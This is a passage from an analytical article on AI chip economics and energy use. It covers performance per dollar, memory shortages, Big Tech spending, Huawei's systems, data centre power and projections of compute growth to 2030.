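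The equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete sooner than the buildings. Alphabet expects its servers and network equipment to last six years and its data centres seven to 40. If a building lasts 20 years, equipment that makes up 65 percent of the initial spending accounts for 86 percent of the yearly cost. A company that adds chips has to replace them every few years to keep its capacity.

### Performance per dollar from 2023 to 2025

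Epoch AI estimated in 2026 how much computing power buyers had received for their money since 2023. The study covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, it divides the combined peak performance of all chips sold by the amount spent on them:

**performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units) / Σ (price × units)**

Chips that sell in larger numbers count for more. The prices are in constant 2025 dollars and cover the accelerator but not the rest of the server.

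To compare performance across number formats, the study multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip therefore scores no higher if it doubles its speed by halving the bits. An H100 does 0.99 petaflops with 16-bit numbers and 1.98 with 8-bit numbers, and scores 15.8 quadrillion bit-operations per second in both cases.

The fitted trend shows performance per dollar growing by 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent), which doubles it every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Between the first and last quarters, it rose by a factor of 2.5 in two and three-quarter years, or about 40 percent a year, which is somewhat slower than the fitted trend.

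The jump is easy to explain from the figures for single chips. The table gives these figures for the last quarter of 2025, with the H100's performance per dollar set to 1.

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Spending in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | $0.6 billion |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | $15.5 billion |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | $32.0 billion |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | $1.3 billion |
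| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | $1.6 billion |

A given chip's value for money hardly improves while it is on sale. The H100's price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, and the study uses a single price for every other chip. Average value for money therefore rises mostly when buyers move to a new generation. The H100 and H200 still accounted for 72 percent of spending in early 2024, but by the end of 2025 the GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79 percent.

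In the same data, spending on these chips rose from about $39 billion in 2023 to $196 billion in 2025, a factor of five, while performance per dollar rose by a factor of about 2.35. Buyers therefore acquired almost 12 times as much new computing power in 2025 as in 2023. Higher spending accounts for 65 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

### What the measure flatters

Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which launched in 2016. The GB300 has about 200 times the performance and costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price, after adjusting for inflation.

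This comparison uses the GB300's score in its best number format, 4-bit. Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300, improved 4-bit but not 16-bit arithmetic, so its 16-bit score is only two-thirds of its 4-bit score. For a developer who trains in 16 bits, the GB300's advantage over the P100 shrinks from 37 times to about 25, and its value on the table's scale falls to 1.55, below that of the cheaper GB200.

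The measure is too strict for other users, such as developers whose models work just as well with 4-bit numbers. These developers get the full benefit of every extra operation, but the measure counts a 4-bit operation as half of an 8-bit one.

Like all peak figures, the score also leaves out memory, networks and software. IFP, a US think tank, estimates that the best Hopper chips (the H100's generation) reach about 70 percent of Blackwell's price-performance for training. By that estimate, Blackwell's price-performance is about 1.4 times theirs, compared with 1.76 and 2.33 times in Epoch AI's table. IFP's estimate is closer to what a developer can expect when training a model in the same number format on both generations.

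Google's and Amazon's chips look cheap mainly because the study prices them differently. Nvidia's price includes its own margin. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. Priced the same way, at its production cost of $6,400, Nvidia's B200 would score about 9, well above Google's TPU v6e. If the TPU were sold at an 80 percent margin, it would cost five times as much and score 1.2. The figures show that Google saves a great deal by avoiding Nvidia's margin, but not that its chips are cheaper to build for the same performance. Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to other companies, so there should eventually be a market price to compare.

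### Which parts are scarce

The study ends in 2025, before memory prices rose sharply. An AI chip needs advanced logic wafers for its compute dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and packaging such as TSMC's CoWoS, and a shortage of any of these can delay production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers.

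Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes one shortage following another. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its CoWoS packaging from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. HBM became the tighter limit during 2025, when US chip designers moved to GPUs with much more memory. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three HBM makers.

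Logic wafers were easier to get because AI companies could outbid makers of phones and PCs. They can afford to, since doubling the price of a wafer would add $900 to the cost of the two dies in a B200, or about $1,100 with packaging losses, which is 3 percent of the GPU's price. But outbidding others works less well as AI takes a larger share of the wafers, and Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck as Rubin and other chips move to TSMC's 3 nm process.

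Adding silicon to each package strains packaging capacity further. By area alone, a CoWoS wafer has room for about 15 of today's 5.5-reticle packages but fewer than six of the 14-reticle packages planned for 2028.

Memory was already the largest cost before the 2026 price rises. Epoch AI finds that memory's share of component spending at the four designers grew from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. Their total component spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

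In 2026 the shortage spread to DRAM in general, the type of memory used to make HBM. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites the research firm Counterpoint's finding that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4 percent. So buyers were paying around 4.5 times as much for the same amount of memory. TrendForce put the quarter's revenue at over $192 billion, up 24.5 percent from the previous quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

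DRAM prices are now rising more slowly, but supply has not recovered. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect the leading manufacturers to supply 30 to 50 percent less for the next two or three quarters. In EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), TrendForce forecasts that general DRAM prices will rise 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter of 2026, followed by smaller increases in 2027.

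The same forecast puts HBM4, the memory in Rubin, at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. Epoch AI assumed $14 to $17 per gigabyte for the B200's memory. Rubin's 288 gigabytes would cost $6,900 to $12,700, more than an entire B200 costs to make. Since Rubin does 3.9 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the B200, buyers would still get more performance per dollar unless Nvidia raised the price almost fourfold. Buyers who need memory capacity more than arithmetic would gain less.

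TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage together will take 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. Combined with its forecast for total spending, this would leave about 9 percent less money for everything else in 2027 than in 2026. The 68 percent forecast is probably too high, at least for Alphabet, whose accounts show all servers and network equipment making up only 65 percent of capital spending. Reaching it would require a large shift of money away from buildings and other hardware. But even if memory's share were much smaller, part of the growth in spending would pay for higher memory prices and add no computing power.

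### The total bill

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, Fitzgerald calculates. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the full year. US investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks reached 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

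Until recently, these companies could pay for construction with the cash from their ordinary business, known as operating cash flow. Epoch AI fitted trends to the quarterly accounts of the four companies and Oracle from 2023 to early 2026. Capital spending was growing by 70 percent a year and operating cash flow by 23 percent. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

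*Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that five Big Tech companies spent $556.9 billion and took in $542.9 billion in the first nine months of the year. Their spending had never before exceeded what they took in, in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over. To free up cash, they cut share buybacks by 83 percent, and some have raised money from investors. Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion by selling shares and $29 billion by borrowing. In October, Microsoft priced $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bond sale since 2017.

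Free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital spending, differs widely between the companies. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) lists third-quarter figures of about −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and +$18.6 billion at Microsoft. Some of the difference has little to do with building data centres. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion EU fine and built up a stock of TPUs to sell, while Microsoft spent less than planned because suppliers delivered capacity late.

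A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because it pays for a server at once but spreads the cost over several years when calculating profit. All five companies remain profitable, and Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year. With negative free cash flow, however, further growth at this pace depends on money from lenders and shareholders as well as customers.

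Growing by adding chips makes price-performance more important. If performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, increasing spending by 70 percent a year buys about 2.5 times as much computing power each year. If performance per dollar stopped improving, spending would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year for the same result.

Many commitments now extend well beyond a year. Alphabet has agreed to $924 billion in future purchases, including infrastructure, inventory and energy, mostly over several years. Anthropic's share-offering documents list $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

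Anthropic may not spend all of that. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of an earlier, slightly lower total depended on conditions or could be terminated. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives a smaller figure for computing alone.

Anthropic's commitments are still very large for a company that had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while some of its contracts require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. Too little capacity would send customers to competitors,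 and too much could leave the company unable to pay. He said Anthropic therefore plans for demand near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects actual demand to exceed about nine times out of ten.

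## How energy use grows with the number of chips

A company pays for a chip once but has to supply it with electricity for as long as it runs. The power that a group of chips needs depends on how fast they work and on their energy efficiency, the number of operations they do per joule:

**power = operations per second / operations per joule**

An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 700 watts, or 1.41 trillion per joule. A thousand H100s at full speed draw 700 kilowatts, and two thousand draw 1.4 megawatts. Adding identical chips doesn't change the operations per joule, so power rises in proportion to computing power. It rises more slowly only if the added chips are more efficient:

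**growth in power = growth in computing power / growth in efficiency**

The largest data centres fit this relationship. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, while the record for power has doubled every ten months, growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. The difference implies that efficiency at these sites improved by about 43 percent a year. Without that improvement, the power record would also have doubled every seven months.

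### More silicon at a lower voltage

Adding chips can save energy if each chip runs more slowly. In the formula P = C·V²·f, a slower clock alone reduces power but not the energy per operation, because the work takes longer. The saving comes from lowering the voltage, which designers can do when the transistors don't have to switch as fast.

Suppose a job that ran on one chip is split evenly between two, each running at half the original clock speed and 0.8 times the voltage. Each chip draws 0.8² × 0.5 = 0.32 times the original dynamic power, which is the power used for switching. Together, the two chips do the same work with 0.64 times the dynamic power and twice the silicon.

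Spreading the work over more chips brings smaller and smaller energy savings, because the supply voltage has to stay above the transistors' threshold and every chip leaks current however slowly it runs. The table is based on the assumptions that clock speed is proportional to the gap between the supply voltage and the threshold, and that each chip's leakage current stays the same. The threshold is set at 60 percent of the normal supply voltage, which fits the example of half speed at 0.8 times the voltage.

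| Chips doing the same work | Voltage | Dynamic power | Total power, 10% leakage at the start | Total power, 20% leakage at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 1.38 |

If leakage makes up 10 percent of the original chip's power, going from two chips to four saves almost no additional power. At 20 percent, eight slow chips use more power than one fast chip. The table slightly overstates power use because leakage falls somewhat when a chip runs cooler and at a lower voltage, but adding chips still eventually stops saving power.

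Chip prices usually limit this sooner. A 36 percent saving on a 1,000-watt GPU is 360 watts, which adds up to about 19,000 kilowatt-hours over six years of continuous use. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is worth $1,900, while a second GPU costs around $35,000. Even at the $6,400 it costs to make a B200, the second GPU would not save enough electricity to pay for itself.

Running GPUs at half speed makes sense only if more power is very hard to get. Ignoring leakage, one megawatt supports 1,000 of these GPUs at full speed or 3,125 at half speed. The larger group does 56 percent more work on the same power, but it needs more than three times as many GPUs.

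In practice, operators slow their chips down much less than that. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* describes a mode called Max-Q, which aims for the most work per watt. NVIDIA says it lets a 500-megawatt site run up to 30 percent more GPUs on the same power. Hashrate Index lists a Vera Rubin rack at about 190 kilowatts in Max-Q and 230 in Max-P, the faster mode. NVIDIA's documentation puts the Max-P figure at 227. Going from 227 to 190 kilowatts per rack makes room for only 19 percent more racks, so the rest of the 30 percent presumably comes from better power management. A site normally reserves enough power for every rack to reach its peak at once, which rarely happens.

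However, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports that Nvidia has also raised Rubin's power rating, from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, to get higher clock speeds and more memory bandwidth. The change might also improve yield, according to the article, presumably because dies that need extra power to reach the target speed would now pass. The two rack settings differ by about 500 watts per GPU, the same as the reported increase, so 1.8 and 2.3 kilowatts may just be the ratings for Rubin's two modes.

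### The energy cost of moving data

Adding chips also means sending more data between them. In 2017, Arunkumar and colleagues listed the approximate energy needed to move one bit over different distances. The table's third column converts these figures to watts for a steady flow of one terabyte per second. The last column gives the total transfer energy for the divided matrix multiplication discussed earlier, in which each GPU does 1,024 operations for every 16-bit number it receives.

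| Where the data travels | Energy per bit | Power for 1 TB/s | Transfer energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a chip | 0.08 pJ | 0.6 W | 0.001 pJ |
| Within a package | 0.5 pJ | 4 W | 0.008 pJ |
| Across a circuit board | 10 pJ | 80 W | 0.16 pJ |
| Between systems | 250 pJ | 2,000 W | 3.9 pJ |

An H100 at full speed uses about 0.7 picojoules in total per 16-bit operation. Receiving the data from another die in the same package would add 1 percent to that, receiving it across a circuit board would add 22 percent, and receiving it from another system would add more than 500 percent.

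Sending data between dies takes much less power within a package than across a circuit board, which is a strong argument for putting more dies in a package. At the 2017 figures, the 10 TB/s link between Blackwell's two dies would take 40 watts. Sending data at the same rate across a circuit board would take 800 watts, nearly as much as a whole B200 uses.

Long links must have become much more energy-efficient since 2017. The GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack use about 166 of its 227 kilowatts, which leaves around 850 watts per GPU for the CPUs, switches, network cards and everything else. Each GPU's cluster link carries 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. At 250 picojoules per bit, traffic in both directions would use 800 watts, almost all of the power left over.

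Co-packaged optics should further reduce the energy per bit by shortening the electrical part of the path. Hashrate Index lists Nvidia's new Spectrum-X network, which uses this technology, as five times more power-efficient than earlier generations. The figure appears to be Nvidia's own, and Hashrate Index doesn't give a value in picojoules per bit. A fivefold cut from 250 picojoules per bit would still leave 50, a hundred times the energy per bit of a link inside a package in 2017.

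Networks still use a small part of the electricity in a data centre. MUFG's *Chart of the Day* (2026) attributes 3 percent to networking and 55 to 60 percent to servers, though the server share probably includes many of the links inside a rack. Networking's share is low partly because developers keep the heaviest traffic within a rack. The share would be much higher if they divided every matrix across the whole cluster.

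Slow links can waste more energy than they save, because a GPU that is waiting for data still draws power. In the 2017 simulation, memory-intensive programs lost 40 percent of their speed when the links between modules ran at 768 GB/s, so each job took about 1.67 times as long. If a waiting GPU draws half its normal power, the job uses a third more energy. The links used only about 0.54 picojoules per bit, so running all four at 3 TB/s instead of 768 GB/s would add less than 40 watts, which is worthwhile for a GPU that draws several hundred.

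### A simulated saving of 4.45 times

Dividing a processor into smaller dies can also reduce the energy spent inside each one. In an October 2026 study, Ibáñez Bolado and colleagues found that a GPU with 16 chiplets in a torus used 4.45 times less energy than a four-chiplet design with the same number of SMs (256), running the same number of instructions. Both designs were simulated, so the result doesn't compare real products. The four-chiplet design apparently used a ring network, which the study treats as standard.

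Most of the difference comes from the crossbar between each chiplet's SMs and its L2 cache, whose wiring can grow with the square of the number of connections. At that rate, four crossbars serving 64 SMs each need 4 × 64² = 16,384 units of wiring, while 16 crossbars serving 16 SMs each need 16 × 16² = 4,096, a quarter as much. In the simulation, the crossbars used the most energy when chiplets had more than roughly 32 SMs each. Going from 16 chiplets to 64 saved little more energy, because the network between the chiplets then used the most.

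The 16-chiplet design also ran 2.4 times as fast. Energy is power multiplied by time, so its average power was only about 1.85 times lower. More than half of the energy saving, on a logarithmic scale, came from the shorter running time. Part of the speedup came from the design's extra memory controllers rather than the split itself.

The model also gives implausible results for large dies. When the four-chiplet GPU grew from 128 to 1,024 SMs, its energy use rose about a hundredfold while its speed rose by only 23 percent. If the smaller version drew 300 watts, the larger one would draw around 37,000. Single-die designs did even worse, using up to 253 times the energy of the chiplet design they were compared with. Nvidia sells a single-die GPU with 132 SMs that runs on 700 watts, and its engineers would redesign a crossbar long before it used as much power as the model predicts. The simulation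 is good evidence that one large crossbar is wasteful, but not that splitting a real GPU into 16 dies would cut its energy use by three-quarters.

### Measured efficiency from the H100 to Rubin

*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) estimated that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips doubled every two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, still gives a gain of roughly 40 percent a year, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years. That doubling time is inconsistent with the 40 percent figure, because it implies a gain of only 29 percent a year. The same page lists Nvidia's B200, from 2024, as doing about three times as much work per watt as the A100, from 2020, which is a gain of 32 percent a year. The recent rate for Nvidia's chips may therefore be closer to 30 percent than to 40.

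The next table compares Nvidia's GPUs using dense performance figures. The power ratings come from MUFG, except the B200's. Sun lists the B200 at 1,000 watts in an eight-GPU server and up to 1,200 in a GB200 rack, and the table uses the lower figure. For Rubin's memory bandwidth, the table uses 22 TB/s, the higher of Nvidia's two published figures.

| GPU | Rated power | 16-bit teraflops per watt | Teraflops per watt in the smallest format | Memory bandwidth per watt |
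|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 (8-bit) | 4.9 GB/s |
| B200 | 1,000 W | 2.3 | 9.0 (4-bit) | 8.0 GB/s |
| B300 | 1,400 W | 1.8 | 10.7 (4-bit) | 5.7 GB/s |
| Rubin | 2,300 W | 1.7 | 15.2 (4-bit) | 9.6 GB/s |

In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is less efficient than the B200 and only 23 percent more efficient than the H100, a gain of less than 6 percent a year. With each GPU using its smallest number format, efficiency rose more than fivefold from the H100 to Rubin, or 56 percent a year. Almost all of the recent improvement has therefore gone to developers who can use 4-bit numbers. Rubin would compare better in its lower-power mode, but its exact speed in that mode is unclear.

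Power per rack has grown faster than power per GPU because Nvidia now puts more GPUs in each fast network. The H100's fast links joined eight GPUs, which together drew 5.6 kilowatts. *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 5*, from valley.town, puts the 72-GPU Blackwell racks at 120 to 140 kilowatts and Vera Rubin at 180 to 220, a little below Nvidia's own maximum.

Nvidia claims much larger gains for complete systems. It says Vera Rubin produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell when running Kimi K2, a large language model, with long prompts. That figure covers only one kind of work. Epoch AI cites another Nvidia claim, of 5.4 times the performance per megawatt.

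The hardware figures explain only part of a tenfold gain. Rubin does 1.4 to 1.7 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per watt as the two Blackwell GPUs, and has 1.2 to 1.7 times their memory bandwidth per watt. Lower cooling overhead adds a little to the gain. Engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. NVIDIA says PUE falls from 1.25 with Blackwell to 1.1 with Vera Rubin, which saves 12 percent of the electricity for the same equipment.

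Software, faster links and the choice of test must account for the rest. A test that requires quick answers from a large model can make the older system look very inefficient, because that system can serve only a few users at that speed. A tenfold gain is possible in such a test, but a company with a different mix of work should expect less. NVIDIA also claims a millionfold gain in tokens per megawatt over six generations of GPUs, which would take 41 years at an improvement of 40 percent a year.

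### How much efficiency is left

Nearly all processors use CMOS, a type of circuit that draws most of its power when its transistors switch. TSMC's roadmap gives a partial estimate of how much more efficient CMOS can become. The power savings from TSMC's N3E process to its A14 process make the same circuit 1.8 to 2 times as efficient between late 2023 and 2028, a gain of about 12 to 15 percent a year. That is less than half the trend of 40 percent a year.

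Better design has to provide the rest, but some past methods, such as using smaller number formats, can't be taken much further. Under the assumptions in the earlier table, lowering the voltage could save up to about half of the dynamic power but would require four times as much silicon. If Dally's 2024 forecast of another tenfold gain is right, the 40 percent trend could continue for almost seven years after the forecast.

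Thermodynamics would allow chips to use far less energy. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is known as Landauer's limit. Rubin uses about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for a 4-bit operation, more than 20 million times as much. But a multiplication erases many bits, and a CMOS circuit also has to charge its wires to a voltage high enough to switch the next transistor reliably. The practical limit for CMOS is therefore much higher than Landauer's, and probably depends more on wires and leakage than on the energy needed to erase information.

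### Huawei's larger systems of weaker chips

Huawei offers a test of whether a company can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. US export controls keep it from using TSMC's best processes, and it relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's leading process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Rubin fits about 224 million.

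Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks. Every chip can send 0.4 TB/s to any other without congestion, a little less than half the speed of the links in a Blackwell rack. The connections between the racks are optical, and Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* reports 6,912 optical modules in one system, or 18 per chip.

Data from two large sites can be used to estimate how efficient these chips are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that mainly uses the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) covers a site in Memphis, Tennessee, that uses Nvidia's B200 and B300. Epoch AI measures each site's computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same total.

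| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power of computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 |

Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing power from each megawatt. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. If the errors at the two sites are independent, the true ratio is probably between 1.5 and 4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives Colossus 2 a higher capacity, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would raise the ratio to 3.3 if the site's power were the same.

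The Horinger figures also give a rough power estimate for CloudMatrix. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 104,700 Ascend 910C chips and 7,700 of the older 910B at the site, with an average of 1.5 kilowatts and 0.72 H100-equivalents per chip. At those rates, CloudMatrix's 384 chips would have about 280 H100-equivalents and draw about 580 kilowatts. A rack of 72 B300s has about 180 H100-equivalents and, at Colossus 2's efficiency, would draw about 155 kilowatts. Huawei's system thus has around 1.5 times the computing power of Nvidia's but uses almost four times the electricity.

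The chips account for most of the gap, and the optical links probably explain only a small part of it. If each of the 6,912 optical modules draws 10 watts, together they draw about 70 kilowatts, an eighth of the total.

Huawei's next systems are much larger. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, connects 8,192 Ascend 950 chips, and the Atlas 960 is to connect 15,488 chips a year later. An Ascend 950 has a peak of one petaflop with 8-bit numbers, about half that of an H100, so the Atlas 950 has a peak of 8.2 exaflops. Fewer than 500 Vera Rubin GPUs, in six or seven racks, have the same peak.

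The Atlas 950 may need nine or ten times as much power as those Nvidia racks. Epoch AI projects that a new building at Horinger will add 135 megawatts for 75,600 Ascend 950s, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the Atlas 950's 8,192 chips would draw nearly 15 megawatts, compared with about 1.5 for the Nvidia racks. This estimate is rough, because the building isn't finished and the chip has only just reached production. If it's right, the Ascend 950 does less 8-bit work per watt than the 910C. One possible reason is that Huawei shrank the two compute dies in each package from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm² each, probably to improve yield.

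Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on some work than their peak arithmetic speeds suggest. The 950DT, the version with HBM, reads memory at 4 TB/s, half the speed of a B300. Generating text depends mainly on memory speed, so two 950DTs could keep up with one B300 if the software were equally good, but together they would use roughly twice the power.

Epoch AI reports that Huawei can't connect 8,192 chips as uniformly as it connects 384. Data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which can become congested. Larger systems suit mixture-of-experts models best, because developers can spread the experts across many chips while each message between chips stays small.

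Huawei has shown that more chips can make up for weaker ones within a single system, as long as the buyer can supply several times the power. A shortage of HBM, rather than electricity, limits its total output in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, which would need around 2.3 to 2.7 gigawatts for the computing equipment. Those chips will provide less than 4 percent of the computing power that Nvidia ships in the same year.

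### Power at the largest sites and worldwide

Single data centres now use as much electricity as large cities. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these estimates for November 2026:

| Site | Power of computing equipment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW |

For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The order of the first two sites is uncertain because the gap between them is much smaller than the likely error. The order also depends on whether cooling and other overhead are counted. Epoch AI accounts for this overhead with a default peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Amazon and 1.4 for most others. With those values, New Carlisle would need 1,244 megawatts in total and Colossus 2 would need 1,324.

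Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips the main manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI added up the rated power of every chip and multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and losses. The chips alone would account for 12 gigawatts, which agrees with the finding in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* that GPUs take about 40 percent of the power in AI data centres.

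The figure for the end of 2026 will be considerably higher. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips that year. If each draws at least as much power as a B300, they add more than 8 gigawatts of chip power, or about 21 gigawatts with the same multiplier of 2.5. Blackwell racks seem to have less overhead, and a multiplier based on their rated power and Nvidia's PUE gives about 14 gigawatts. If buyers install all the new chips and keep the old ones running, all AI chips together could need 45 to 50 gigawatts, even without counting other makers' sales in 2026.

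These figures are the power the chips could draw at full load. Drawing 30 gigawatts continuously for a year would use about 260 terawatt-hours. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) estimates that all data centres, including those that don't run AI, use roughly 450 terawatt-hours a year, or around 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. AI chips spend part of their time idle or below full power, so their share of that total is smaller than their capacity suggests. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts AI at a few percent of yearly electricity use in the United States, compared with 12 percent for air conditioning.

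Demand is growing quickly from this base. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and that use by AI-focused data centres grew even faster, while total electricity demand rose by 3 percent. More efficient chips haven't slowed this growth much because companies have used the efficiency gains to do more computing. Epoch AI finds that the power drawn per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly flat, since efficiency and performance per dollar have improved at similar rates. As long as that holds, a company that spends 70 percent more on chips also needs about 70 percent more power for them.

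## Forecasts of how long this growth can last

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

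Epoch AI also reports that the total capacity of all AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This is faster than the growth in sales, partly because it includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will slow toward that rate, since each year's sales will make up about 60 percent of everything sold to date.

Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than either. But Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply.

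### A projection to 2030

If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, annual spending has to grow by a factor of 2.5/1.49, or about 1.7. If energy efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, the power needed for each year's new chips grows by a factor of 2.5/1.4, or about 1.8. The growth in spending is realistic for now, since capital spending at the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70 percent a year.

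The table extends these rates to 2030 and repeats the calculation with both gains halved and with no gains. It starts from AI capital spending of $1 trillion in 2026, a level that Epoch AI says the industry is approaching. The assumed power needs are 20 gigawatts for the chips sold in 2026, including cooling and other overhead, and 50 gigawatts for all AI chips at the end of that year. Both are round numbers based on the earlier estimates. In every column, the chips sold in 2030 have 39 times the computing power of those sold in 2026.

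| | Recent gains continue | Gains halve | No gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in performance per dollar | 49% | 24.5% | 0% |
| Yearly gain in energy efficiency | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Yearly growth in spending | 1.68× | 2.01× | 2.5× |
| Yearly growth in power for new chips | 1.79× | 2.08× | 2.5× |
| Spending in 2030 | $7.9 trillion | $16 trillion | $39 trillion |
| Power for chips sold in 2030 | 200 GW | 380 GW | 780 GW |
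| Power for all AI chips, end of 2030 | 470 GW | 740 GW | 1,320 GW |

Even the figures in the first column look out of reach without an economic transformation. Spending of $7.9 trillion is about a quarter of current US economic output, and using 470 gigawatts continuously would take about 14 percent of the world's current electricity. Without any gains, spending in 2030 would exceed total current US output.

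With recent gains, spending over the next two years would be less extreme, reaching $1.7 trillion in 2027 and $2.8 trillion in 2028. On this projection, 2.5-fold growth could continue for a while longer, but four more years of it is unlikely.

Computing power could still grow quickly on a more modest budget if chips keep improving. If spending only doubles between 2026 and 2030, which is 19 percent a year, the computing power sold would grow 1.8-fold a year with chips improving at their recent rate, 1.5-fold at half that rate and 1.2-fold with no improvement.

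### How the measures differ

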